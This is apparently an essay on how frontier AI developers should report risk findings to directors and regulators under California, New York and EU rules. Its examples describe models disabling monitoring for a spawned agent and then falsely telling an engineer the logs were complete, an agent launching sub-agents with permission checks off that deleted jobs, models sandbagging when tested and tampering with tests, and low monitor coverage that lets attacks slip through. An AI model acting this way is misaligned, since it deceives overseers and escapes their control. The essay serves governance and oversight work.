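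Charnock and colleagues suggest addressing METR's concern about self-scrutiny by having outside reviewers agree to keep their findings confidential. They describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A company is more likely to invite such an attack if it won't have to publish every failure soon afterward.

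Restricting access to risk information can also lead reviewers to miss things. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information about the risks from AI agents that they used in-house. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay from METR's side of the project, says that for months only a tiny group there could see and discuss all of it. New considerations emerged once the companies had finished their redactions and more people could join the discussion. A board committee that shares the hacking test with only three directors and a lawyer might miss useful questions for the same reason.

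One partial remedy is to tell readers whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. A developer could put a similar sentence at the top of every version drawn from its common record. It could then still leave out how the model broke in, but it couldn't honestly leave out the detector's failure rate.

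The objection is strongest against a single document for all readers, because the most cautious editor then controls the only text. A common record helps if testers enter their findings and doubts before anyone edits a version. It doesn't remove the problem, because regulators and courts may also ask for the record, and some testers will write more cautiously as a result. A company has to accept a little of that caution if it wants outsiders to be able to check its account.

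### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Insurers and their supervisors use agreed measures of solvency. Under Solvency II, an insurer's capital requirement is the amount it would need to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the standard formula gives €400 million and the insurer's own assessment gives €480 million because of its flood business, everyone can see the €80 million difference and ask for an explanation. European Commission rules require the supervisory report to compare the insurer's own estimate of its needs with the legal requirement and the capital it holds.

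AI risk has no such measure, so nobody can convert 3 successful break-ins in 100 attempts into an agreed amount of danger. The directors might consider the risk low because the model usually failed, while the AI Office considers it high because an attacker can try a hundred times in an afternoon. An identical report would give both the same result, but they could still interpret it differently.

An insurer can hold more capital against a risk and pay for the damage afterwards. A developer could set aside money for lawsuits, but that money would not undo a biological attack. The developer's safeguards have to prevent the harm, and there is no standard formula for measuring how well they do that.

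Climate risk may be a closer comparison, because insurers find it hard to measure. EIOPA told supervisors in 2021 to expect climate scenarios in insurers' ORSAs. EIOPA's *Public Statement on the Monitoring Exercise on the Use of Climate Change* (2025) found significant progress but continuing problems with quality, consistency and comparability. GRC Report's *EIOPA Sees Progress but Flags Gaps in Insurers’ Climate Risk Integration* adds that insurers used inconsistent methods, patchy data and short planning horizons. Insurers had experienced supervisors and a settled reporting system, and climate change moves more slowly than AI. Frontier developers will therefore probably take longer to produce comparable reports, even if they all choose the same design.

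Word choice matters more when there is no agreed measure of risk. An insurer that calls its capital position "comfortable" must also report its capital ratio, whereas a developer that calls a risk "moderate" may have no such figure to report. Each version should therefore repeat the underlying results, including how many times the model succeeded and under what conditions, so that readers can judge whether the description is accurate.

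Supervision also differs. The ORSA filing can be a short summary partly because an insurance commissioner can examine the material behind it. Cal OES has no express power to do the same, so an internal-use summary of the same length gives it much less assurance.

### When each design is the better choice

Giving the board and the regulator the same document suits short, factual reports that require no decision. If a model deceives its developer in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, the directors can read the same report as Cal OES, with a separate note on what management wants to do next. A full risk report could also work this way in a company with one model and a small, technically expert board, especially if the company deals with only one regulator. A shared document is also worth its drawbacks after directors have caught management telling them something different from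 what it told the state, because management has already failed to be candid and there is less candour to lose.

Separate reports are better when the reader needs an independent view. Each signatory of the White House accord has promised to appoint an outside auditor, which should work from the raw evidence and write its own conclusions. If the auditor only edited management's record, the board committee would not get an independent opinion. Internal audits and employee complaints about the safety team should also be reported separately. Someone still has to compare these reports with management's and explain any conflict to the directors.

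For a large frontier developer that reports to California, New York and the AI Office, a common record with several versions is usually the best choice. The readers need different amounts of detail on different dates, but they should all get the same test results and the same judgement of the risk. If the executive responsible for the launch can change a finding or delete a tester's doubts, every version may be wrong in the same way. Someone outside the product and research teams should therefore control the record, and should be able to go to the board committee without the chief executive's permission.

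Such a company should also adopt the insurers' attestation, which it can do without a new law. Each time it files an internal-use summary or a Model Report, the executive responsible for risk would sign a statement that the directors had received a copy. Directors wouldn't have to read every page of a Model Report, but they could compare the regulator's version with the board report and check whether the 10% appeared in both.

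## What the common record should contain

No law lists what a common record should contain. Two papers from 2026 come closest to a standard, and they are far more specific than the statutes. Both deal with models that developers use in-house, so a company planning a launch has to add to them.

### A report built around two threats

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single format meant to satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. The paper comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and is mainly for companies' safety teams, but also for regulators and auditors. It illustrates what such reports would cover with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic's staff had an early version from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the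 model.

The format covers two threats. The model might do harm on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor might misuse it, steal it or tamper with it. The company examines each threat for means, motive and opportunity:

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Could it do serious damage and hide what it was doing? | Does it misbehave when it seems to be unobserved? | What can it reach, and would anyone notice? |
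| An insider | How much more could someone do with this model than with public ones? | How does the company vet staff, and how often do they break security rules? | How many people can use the unfiltered version or copy the weights? |

A company can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means, motive or opportunity to cause harm, but some of these arguments hold up longer than others. The claim that a model isn't capable enough to do damage weakens with every new model. The claim that monitoring would catch it is strongest when people regularly try to get past the monitoring. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a very capable model that the company uses everywhere will have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also hard to measure, since models sometimes behave well only because they have worked out that they are being tested. A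 company should therefore give evidence on all three, so that its case doesn't fail because of one bad result.

The paper also has rules for writing the report. The company should present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, admit uncertainty and put bounds on it where possible, and explain why it has left out any of the recommended kinds of evidence. In its assessment of GPT-5, for example, METR explained that the model's limited ability to act on its own made some sabotage tests unnecessary. Without such an explanation, a reader can't tell whether the company decided against a test or overlooked it.

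Evidence about insiders goes to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because details of how a company vets and monitors its staff would help a dishonest employee. The same caution applies to AI models, and Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider whether a misbehaving one could read what they publish. The common record needs more protection than published documents because it would list every known weakness in the monitoring. If the engineers' coding assistant can search the company's internal documents, the record should be stored where the assistant can't search.

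### When a new report is due

Delaney and colleagues use a decision tree with three questions to determine when a company should report to the regulator:

1. **Is the system riskier than anything the company has released?** It would be if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. Adding one tool or fixing a bug doesn't count. If the answer is no, the company owes only its baseline legal reports.
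2. **Has something undermined the previous safety case?** This happens if the means, motive or opportunity has increased, or after a serious and unforeseen incident. The company then has 14 days to send an update, which can be limited to the affected part if the rest of the argument still holds. A company with no safety case yet must write one.
3. **Have three months passed since the last report?** If so, a quarterly report is due, though it can largely repeat the last one if little has changed.

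The quarterly report is a backstop for the problem Kwon and Casper raised, in which many small changes add up to a much more dangerous model. The 14-day limit is the paper's own proposal. Neither state requires such an update between summaries, and the EU Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for most updates to a Model Report.

In the earlier example, the safety team repeats its hacking test with better tools and finds that the model can do far more damage. The model hasn't changed, but the company's argument about the model's means has failed, so an update would probably be due within 14 days if the company still uses a version riskier than the one it released.

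The question about scope is the weak point, because the company decides for itself whether a system is riskier than its public models. In a footnote, the paper partly fixes this by recommending that a developer send at least a brief report on any model above SB 53's computing threshold, even if it considers the model no riskier than its public ones, because the law applies to all such models.

The claim that one format can satisfy all three regimes also needs qualifying. The format could supply most of an internal-use summary but only part of a Model Report, which must also cover customers' use of the model and risks such as large-scale manipulation. The paper also leaves out accidents. The format would not cover a model that wiped a customer's database because it misinterpreted an instruction, even though directors would want to hear about it.

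### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues provide a table of fifteen questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The questions include what share of the company's internal computing goes to the models, whether the models work unsupervised for minutes or for days, whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors, and which uses the company forbids.

They give priority to four questions that they think would be valuable to outsiders and cost companies little:

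- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

One reason given for including this information is that companies already produce much of it. For example, OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents, and Anthropic's policy commits it to covering internal models in its risk reports if they may pose risks beyond those of its public models. The question about the training pipeline matters because an error or sabotage there could pass into the next model.

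The common record needs a full list of the company's internal deployments, because without it nobody can check whether a report covered the riskiest model. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has at any one time and how long each has been running, but gave these questions a lower priority, which may be right for a report to outsiders.

### How the proposals compare

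Both papers call for reports on what the models can do, what staff use them for, how much freedom they have, who has access, and whether the safeguards have survived a deliberate attack. Reports would be due about every three months, with extra ones after significant changes. Charnock and colleagues discuss the safety-case trigger favourably, but would also have companies report any new use of a model on sensitive internal work, even if they believe the existing safety case already covers it. They admit that such new uses could be frequent enough to tempt companies to rush their reports.

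The papers define internal models differently. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internal if it does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core systems, even if anyone can buy the same model. Delaney and colleagues count unreleased models, and released ones that have greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters inside the company.

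If a company let its public model approve changes to its own training code, Charnock and colleagues would want a report straight away. Under the other proposal, the wider access makes this internal use, but the decision tree's examples of riskier systems concern a model's abilities, safeguards and training. The company could plausibly answer no to the question about scope and report nothing extra. The common record should therefore use the broader definition, which is based on the work a model does.

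The fifteen questions and a safety case also require different kinds of writing. A company could answer all fifteen questions accurately without concluding whether its use of the model was safe. A safety case has to reach a conclusion, but the company might select the evidence that supports it. Keeping findings and judgements in separate fields helps with both problems, because a reader can look at the evidence without first accepting the company's view of it.

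Neither proposal would give directors enough information to make a decision. A director would learn how often the detector misses attacks, but not what would be lost by waiting for a better one. Neither proposal would require management's alternatives or the names of those who object. The company that writes the report also supplies the required counterarguments, so it can choose ones it knows how to answer. These are gaps only for directors, since both papers mainly concern what outsiders should learn.

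### The fields and the law

The common record below combines the two proposals and adds what directors need. Its clause numbers for SB 53 follow AGORA's online copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with ".12" and ".13" standing for sections 22757.12 and 22757.13. The clause numbers for RAISE follow the New York State Senate's text, and those for the Code follow its safety chapter as published by the European Commission (2025). An asterisk marks a field that neither SB 53, RAISE nor the Code requires a company to report.

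| Field | SB 53 | RAISE | EU Code | Director's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and variant | .12(c)(1)(C)–(E) | 1421(3)(a)(iii)–(v) | 7.1(1), 7.1(3) | Which version does this finding describe? |
| Uses and permissions | .12(a)(10), .12(c)(1)(F)–(G) | 1421(1)(j), 1421(3)(a)(vi)–(vii) | 7.1(1), 7.1(2) | Who uses it, and what can it reach? |
| Capability findings | .12(a)(2), .12(c)(2)(A)–(B) | 1421(1)(b), 1421(3)(b)(i)–(ii) | 7.3(1)(e)–(f) | What serious harm could it do? |
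| Behaviour findings | .12(a)(10), .12(d) | 1421(1)(j), 1422(2) | 7.1(1), 7.3(1)(e) | Does it do things nobody asked for? |
| Safeguards and their test results | .12(a)(3)–(5), .12(a)(7) | 1421(1)(c)–(e), 1421(1)(g) | 7.3(2)–(3) | What would stop it, and how often does that fail? |
| Incidents | .13(a), .13(c) | 1422(1), 1422(3) | 7.6, 9.2–9.3 | What has already gone wrong? |
| Residual risk | .12(c)(2)(B), .12(d) | 1421(3)(b)(ii), 1422(2) | 7.2(1), 7.3(1)(d) | How much danger is left? |
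| Uncertainty | None | None | 7.2(2), 7.3(1)(b) | What could prove this wrong? |
| Dissent* | None | None | None | Who disagrees, and why? |
| Decision requested* | None | None | None | What are we choosing between? |
| Owner and date | None | None | 7.6, 8.1 | Who is responsible, and how old is the evidence? |

Some of these matches are loose. The clauses under .12(a) and 1421(1) require a company to describe its methods in its framework, not to report each result. The state clauses beside "model and variant" cover only basic facts such as the release date and supported languages. A company could satisfy them without mentioning that its engineers use a different version from its customers.

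### What each entry should say

The common record needs a separate entry for each variant of a model. The engineers' version of the model from the hacking test might refuse nothing, while the customers' version refuses most requests to attack a network. If both versions shared an entry, someone could use the customers' refusal rate to reassure Cal OES about the engineers' version.

The **uses and permissions** field records what the model can access and do. Delaney and colleagues suggest asking whether it can run commands, how much of its code is deployed without human review, and whether it can extend its own access. They also suggest counting the employees who can use versions with reduced filters. Those counts belong in the restricted part of the record with the rest of the insider evidence.

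The European Commission's glossary for the Code gives senior management as an example of an insider threat, so the executives who prepare the board report may be among the people that insider-threat controls are meant to monitor. The head of security should therefore report conclusions about insiders directly to the board committee, while the details of the monitoring stay with the few people who run it.

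**Capability findings.** The record would list the hacking result as 3 successes in 100 attempts, with the tools, the time allowed and the version tested. The entry should also include public models' results on the same test. Delaney and colleagues add measures from the company's own work, such as the share of programming tasks in its codebase that the model can complete. Public benchmarks may not show how useful or dangerous a model is on the systems it can access.

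**Behaviour findings.** The record should cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, because a model that tries to break into a network without being asked poses a different problem from one that is only able to. Evidence includes "honeypot" tests, which give the model what looks like an unwatched chance to act against the company, and cases where it cheated to get a better score, for instance by tampering with the test. Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for including odd behaviour seen in everyday use, to catch warning signs early. They would also have a company explain why serious misbehaviour seen in another developer's model is unlikely in its own.

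The record should include safeguards and their test results. For a monitor, these should cover the detection rate, the false alarm rate, and the number of alarms that people actually review. A detection rate means little without the other two figures. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary sessions. With 100,000 sessions a day, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. If staff can check only 200 alarms a day, chosen at random, they will find about 18% of the attacks.

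**Incidents.** The legal definitions are too narrow for this field because most of the states' categories require that someone was hurt. The record should also include near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The company can then mark which legal definitions each event meets. If it records only clearly reportable events, nobody can later check its decisions not to report the others.

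**Residual risk** is the company's judgement of the danger that remains once the safeguards are in place. Delaney and colleagues would judge internal use by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with public AI models and other tools. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because SB 53 excludes information only if it is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad category of general-purpose models to which frontier models belong). A company can't claim that exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Charnock and colleagues also worry that companies will point to competitors with weaker governance to justify their own. The entry should state the risk itself first and then the comparison.

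The entry should include the uncertainty in the test result. If a model succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts to attack a test network, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%. That range accounts only for chance. The test network might also be easier to attack than a real one, or the model might have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. The entry should list such doubts, along with a further test that would reduce each one.

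The common record should include dissent in the words of the people who disagree, whether or not they give their names. California's anonymous channel for employees is the nearest legal equivalent, but a tester who merely thinks a risk rated "moderate" should be "high" probably couldn't use it. The Code encourages staff to challenge risk decisions but doesn't require companies to report those challenges.

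Managers should be able to reply to a dissent but not edit it. The company doesn't have to give regulators the dissenting tester's name. Leaving out the substance of the dissent is more dangerous, because a summary that presents a disputed judgement as settled could be misleading.

In the **decision requested** field for the autumn launch, management would ask the directors to choose between releasing on time with the present detector, waiting six weeks for the better one, and releasing first to a small group of vetted customers. Management would also give the cost of each option, its recommendation and the date by which the board must answer. If the company fills in this field before the board meets, it will have most of the account of its decision that a Model Report requires, including the options it rejected.

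Each entry should name an owner, the executive who must act if the risk gets worse. New York requires a company to name three contacts, but their job is to receive officials' questions. Each entry also needs separate dates for the evidence and the judgement, because a conclusion from September may depend on a test from May. Delaney and colleagues sensibly let companies reuse expensive tests that remain valid, but the company should have to record why the older result still applies.

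### One finding, two entries

Some findings need two entries for residual risk because the laws cover different dangers. The safety team now runs its hacking test another 100 times with a skilled person directing the model. The model succeeds 40 times, compared with 3 when it worked alone.

The 40 successes probably fall outside the states' definition of catastrophic risk because a person was directing the model. The Code's definition of cyber offence includes making large, sophisticated attacks significantly easier for malicious people, so the AI Office would be more interested in the 40 than in the 3.

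A company might reasonably conclude that the catastrophic risk from unsupervised cyberattacks is low, because its model rarely succeeds alone, and that the systemic risk from assisted attacks is high. It should record both conclusions, each with the legal definition it applies, because a single entry reading "cyberattack risk: moderate" would be wrong under both definitions. Both conclusions would refer to the same entry for the test results, so the company would need to write up those results only once.

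The directors should see both conclusions. If Cal OES receives only the one about unsupervised attacks, the summary should say that it leaves out attacks directed by a person. Otherwise, an official who later read "high" in the Model Report would have good reason to think the company had played down the risk to California.

The same difference affects the evidence on insiders. An employee who used the model to attack a bank would be directing it, so the state definition might not cover the attack, however much damage it did. Some of Delaney and colleagues' recommendations on insiders therefore go beyond what an internal-use summary must contain. They acknowledge exceeding the legal minimum and defend these recommendations as a way to close a safety gap.

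### Would companies stop at the template?

A company given a list of fields to report may report nothing else. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers could treat any standard as "a ceiling rather than a floor". They respond that their list isn't exhaustive and that later work should improve it, but this is unlikely to persuade a lawyer who wants to file as little as possible.

Whether a template would raise or lower the standard of these summaries depends on what companies send now. According to Delaney and colleagues, many of their recommendations reflect assessments that leading developers such as Anthropic have already published. A company that publishes such assessments could use a template as an excuse to cut back to the standard headings, while one that sends Cal OES two sentences would have to write much more. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which kind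 of company is more common. But because the statute allows a summary of only two sentences, a template would probably raise the general standard.

The law gives companies only limited encouragement to go further. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their transparency reports but offers no reward for doing so, and New York left that sentence out of RAISE. The ban on misleading statements has more force, because a company that completed every field but concealed a serious danger outside those fields could still have given a false impression. New York's DFS office can also add reporting requirements as it learns what is missing, so a template is less likely to stay fixed in New York than in California.

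Templates also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend two public benchmarks of programming and AI research, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but note that the best models may soon score too highly for the results to be informative. A field that named those tests could be useless within a year, with companies still reporting near-perfect scores. The fields should therefore cover what the model can do, and the safety team should choose the test and explain any change.

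A company can also add one open entry to every report, where the head of safety describes the danger that most worries the team and that no other field covers, or signs a statement that there isn't one. The entry should go to the board committee unedited. If the same worry appears twice, the company should give it its own field.

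## Producing the versions over one quarter

Testers add to a common record every day, so two reports written a week apart can differ even if nobody is hiding anything. A company can avoid most of this by drawing every version from the record as it stood on one date. The work has seven steps:

1. Freeze the record. Save a copy that nobody can change, and put later evidence in a dated addendum.
2. Have the safety team approve the findings. Testers check each entry against the raw results before anyone writes for an audience.
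3. Draft the versions. Start with the fullest, usually the Model Report, so that writers produce the shorter ones mainly by cutting.
4. Log every omission, with the reason and whether it would change the reader's view of the risk.
5. Obtain sign-off from people who can check what they are signing.
6. Deliver each version, and keep an exact copy of what each reader received.
7. Correct mistakes in the record first, then in every version that repeated them.

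Anthropic already sets a cutoff date for the evidence in its periodic Risk Reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), each report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. A report may include newer information, but Anthropic doesn't promise that this information is complete. The August 2026 report used all 30 days, from 15 July to 14 August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) remarked that a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

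### The deadlines in a hypothetical quarter

The hypothetical developer in this example is large enough to face the heaviest state duties, has signed the EU Code, and sent Cal OES its most recent internal-use summary on 31 December 2026. Its engineers start using a new model on Monday 4 January 2027, and the company releases it on Monday 22 March.

On Wednesday 10 February, while working for an engineer, the model starts a second agent with monitoring switched off, then tells the engineer that the logs cover everything. The safety team finds out at 3 p.m. that day. The second agent could reach the computer cluster on which the company is training its next model, so the team concludes that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk and that both states' incident rules apply. Nobody was hurt, and no model weights left the company.

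| Date in 2027 | What is due | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 1 January | Disclosure statement on file with the DFS office | New York |
| Saturday 13 February, 3 p.m. | Incident report, 72 hours after the discovery | New York |
| Thursday 25 February | Incident report, 15 days after the discovery | California |
| Monday 22 March | Transparency report | California, New York |
| Monday 22 March | Model Report | EU |
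| Wednesday 31 March | Internal-use summary | California, New York |
| Wednesday 31 March | Employees' anonymous concerns shared with directors | California |
| Wednesday 22 September | First six-monthly update of the Model Report, unless an exception applies | EU |

New York's incident deadline falls on the Saturday of Presidents' Day weekend, so the company needs someone on call who can approve a filing. If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had to warn an authority by 3 p.m. on Thursday 11 February.

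No European incident deadline applies here because the Code would treat the event as a near miss. If the model had copied out its own weights, a first report would have been due five days later, on Monday 15 February. The company might have argued that the Code did not yet apply to an unreleased model, but it would have had little time to do so.

Neither state specifies when a developer's first quarter begins. Three months from the start of New York's law would end on 1 April, and three months from the model's first internal use would end on 4 April, so filing by 31 March would meet either deadline. But if the company filed on 31 March, the states would receive the summary nine days after customers received the model. The company could send it on 17 March instead, although the next one would then arguably be due on 17 June.

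If the company responds to the incident by materially changing its safety framework on 1 March, it must publish the new text and its reasons by 31 March. If the AI Office agrees to the maximum delay, the full Model Report could arrive as late as Monday 12 April, or Wednesday 14 April if Good Friday and Easter Monday don't count as business days.

### When the directors meet

The board committee has to meet late enough to see the investigation of the incident and early enough to stop the release. Working backwards from 22 March gives this calendar:

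- **Thursday 28 January.** The committee holds its first meeting of the year. Management explains how engineers are using the model and asks which tests the directors want before a release.
- **Friday 26 February.** The company freezes the record, a day after its California incident report is due and 24 days before the release.
- **Wednesday 3 March.** The safety team approves the findings.
- **Tuesday 9 March.** Directors receive the board report, the draft Model Report and the log of omissions.
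- **Monday 15 March.** The committee meets and decides whether the release can go ahead.
- **Wednesday 17 March.** Executives sign the final versions, and the internal-use summary goes to both states.
- **Friday 19 March.** The head of safety confirms in writing that nothing learned since the freeze changes a finding.

The January meeting matters because the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A test that directors request on 28 January has barely enough time to finish before the freeze. If they first asked for it on 15 March, it would run until at least 12 April, and the company would have to postpone the launch. Directors are less likely to ask for a test if it means missing a public release date.

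Engineers are already using the model by January, so the company should have finished its review of internal use in December and sent the committee the result. Anthropic did such a review for Model 2, an internal model more capable than any it had released. According to thezvi, the review was much shorter than one before a release and consisted mostly of discussions among key people, although Anthropic first used the model only where its controls were stronger. The blog suggests that the main review could come at this earlier stage, since internal use may be the greater danger.

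In Anthropic's procedure, executives approve a Risk Report before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see it. Both bodies have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risk from other developers' models. This order is reasonable for a periodic report that isn't tied to a launch, but it would involve directors too late in a release decision, because executives would already have made the choice.

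### One finding in three versions

Between 4 January and 26 February, engineers ran 250,000 sessions in which the model worked as an agent. Monitoring software checked 230,000 of them, or 92%, and raised three serious alerts. Two were about honest mistakes by the model, and the third was about the incident of 10 February.

Coverage on the training cluster was well below the average: the software checked only 3,000 of 15,000 sessions (20%), compared with about 97% elsewhere. Staff staged 50 attacks in monitored sessions, and the software caught 45 (90%). If an agent attacked the cluster, the company would therefore have about an 18% chance of catching it (20% × 90%), assuming an attack was equally likely in any session there.

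The directors' version, sent on 9 March, might read:

> The monitor checked 92% of agent sessions but only 20% of those on the training cluster, where we would catch fewer than one attack in five. It raised three serious alerts, two of which were mistakes. In the third, the model switched off monitoring for a second agent and told an engineer that everything was logged. We may have missed other cases on the cluster. Full monitoring there will take four weeks to build and will slow training by 5%. The head of research rates the risk low and wants the model to keep its access until then, while the head of safety rates it moderate and wants to suspend access. We ask you to decide whether the model keeps its access.

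The committee suspends access on 15 March. Two days later, Cal OES and the DFS office receive this:

> From 4 January to 26 February 2027, automated monitoring checked 230,000 of 250,000 internal agent sessions (92%). It checked 3,000 of 15,000 sessions (20%) on a cluster used to train future models. It raised three serious alerts, including one for the 10 February incident, which we have reported separately. In tests, it caught 45 of 50 staged attacks. We may have missed other incidents on the cluster. Management rates the catastrophic risk as low, but the head of safety rates it as moderate. On 15 March, a board committee suspended the model's access to the cluster until full monitoring is in place. For security reasons, we have left out how the model switched off monitoring.

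The public version appears in the system card on 22 March:

> We monitored 92% of the sessions in which our staff used this model as an agent, but a much smaller share on some of our most sensitive systems. The monitor raised three serious alerts. In one case, the model switched off monitoring for another agent and gave a false account of what it had done. We may have missed similar behaviour. Our experts disagree about whether the remaining risk is low or moderate. We have suspended the model's access to the systems concerned. We have withheld the exact monitoring coverage of those systems and the method the model used to switch off monitoring, because an attacker could exploit that information.

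Directors get "fewer than one attack in five" because they have to decide what to do about the gap, and that figure is the most direct measure of its size. The states get the underlying counts so that officials can do their own calculation. They don't need the 5% slowdown, which affected the committee's choice but isn't evidence about the danger. The state version includes the committee's decision, which the directors' version could not include.

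The public version replaces "20%" with "a much smaller share" and the mention of the training cluster with "some of our most sensitive systems", because the exact details would help a thief or a misbehaving model choose where to act. Readers get less precision but still learn that the monitoring was weakest where it mattered most. All three versions keep the admission that the company may have missed something and report the disagreement over the rating.

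The following version would mislead:

> We monitor more than 90% of our AI agents' activity. The monitor raised only three serious alerts, and we investigated and resolved all of them.

The 92% is a share of sessions, not of activity, and one unmonitored session on the cluster might run for days. "Only three" suggests that serious problems are rare, but the monitor could not raise an alert in the 20,000 sessions it didn't check. "Resolved" is true of the alerts, but the gap in monitoring remains. The company could probably defend most of these words one by one and still break the state bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

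Anthropic's August report gave separate monitoring rates for different kinds of internal traffic, which avoided the problem of a single average. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review by the security blog rud.is, lists the rates. Monitors checked every response with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of some other traffic in which models used tools, and 0.02% of the rest. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all came from the traffic monitored at 0.2%.

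The August report also shows why unmonitored sessions deserve their own sentence. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, the company learned of this only from the deletions. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this.

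### What to leave out, and how to log it

The log for the monitoring finding could look like this:

| Detail | Directors | States | Public | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model switched off monitoring | Restricted annex | Left out | Left out | Security |
| Coverage of the training cluster | 20% | 20% | "A much smaller share" | Security |
| How the company built the monitor | Left out | Left out | Left out | Trade secret; no effect on the rating |
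| The engineer's name | Left out | Left out | Left out | Privacy |
| The cost of full monitoring | 5% slower training | Left out | Left out | Not evidence about the risk |

The Model Report needs its own column because the Code's redaction rule is narrower. Under that rule, the company couldn't cite its own security or trade secrets as a reason to remove the method from a description of the monitor's limitations.

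Goodwin reads SB 53 as letting a company redact its internal-use summary on the same grounds as its public reports, but the statute does not expressly allow this. The safer course is to mark the omission, as the state version above does, and offer to show officials the missing detail in person.

Privacy isn't one of the states' grounds for redaction either, although a company may redact what another law requires it to protect. Writing "an engineer" instead of a name from the start avoids the question of whether the name can be redacted. Anthropic's policy lists privacy, along with legal compliance, intellectual property and public safety, but it also allows redactions for reasons outside the list. A company subject to the state laws should not copy that open-ended wording for its transparency reports.

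Someone also has to judge whether the omissions together make the public version misleading. Anthropic calls a report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. That is a good test to apply to the whole log, since cuts that are harmless individually can together remove the reason for a rating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes giving this judgement to outside evaluators working inside the company. The developer would have a narrow right to redact the evaluators' reports, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Auditors appointed under the White House accord could do the same for management's own versions.

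Directors need less security detail than the safety team, but they must be able to get it. In the example, the whole committee reads that the model can switch off monitoring and that engineers are fixing the flaw. An annex explains how the model does this. The chair and one technically expert director read the annex on a company device that can't copy, print or forward it, and nobody sends it to a personal email account. The head of security answers their questions and records who opened the annex. The other members know it exists, and any of them can ask to read it.

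Anthropic circulates its full text more widely. Under its policy, at least 200 employees receive the final, unredacted Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. This makes a leak more likely, but it also lets many employees notice if the public version is misleading. A company could reasonably share its findings that widely and restrict only the instructions for defeating its controls.

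### Who signs

In the hypothetical company, the head of safety signs the findings after the testers have checked them. The head of research can comment on the findings but can't change them. The head of security and a lawyer sign the log of omissions, because they know what an attacker could use and what the law permits. The head of safety then confirms that each version still gives a fair account of the risk.

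The executive responsible for risk signs every version that leaves the company, and a statement, borrowed from insurers, that directors have received a copy. The chief executive, who made the final decision to release, also signs the transparency report. An executive who signed a report in March saying that the company monitored 20% of sessions on its training cluster will find it harder to tell an interviewer in April that the company monitors everything.

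Directors should not sign the reports. Their job is to question management's account, and a director who has signed it has a reason to defend it. The minutes should record what the directors received, asked and decided.

This takes too long for an incident report due in 72 hours. On 13 February, the head of safety and one executive on duty should be enough, and the committee can receive the same report when it goes to the DFS office.

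Anthropic collects internal criticism of its draft Risk Report and gives it to the board and the trust along with the final text. This practice is worth copying because it lets directors see what the reviewers objected to, even if the final wording no longer shows it.

### Privilege and old drafts

Some companies route sensitive reports through their lawyers, hoping to keep the reports out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. A memo on whether the February incident meets New York's definition should qualify. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that the privilege covers communications, not the facts in them, so the engineer who saw what the model did could still have to testify about it.

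A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit, but the protection often fails for technical reports. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. Customers sued, and a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report because it would have commissioned much the same work for business reasons. Capital One had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant.

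A frontier developer's risk report has a weaker claim to privilege, because the law requires the company to produce much of it. Sending a privileged document to Cal OES would probably also end the privilege, since most federal courts don't let a company show a document to the government and then withhold it from private opponents. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that advice from in-house lawyers isn't privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. The Commission may well take the same view under the AI Act.

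The safety team should write the facts and the risk judgement in an ordinary business document, assuming that a court may read it. Lawyers can advise the directors in a separate memo on whether the company has broken the law and what it might owe. If only the lawyers' memo described an incident, the company would have to choose between keeping the memo privileged and using it to prove that its directors had known the facts.

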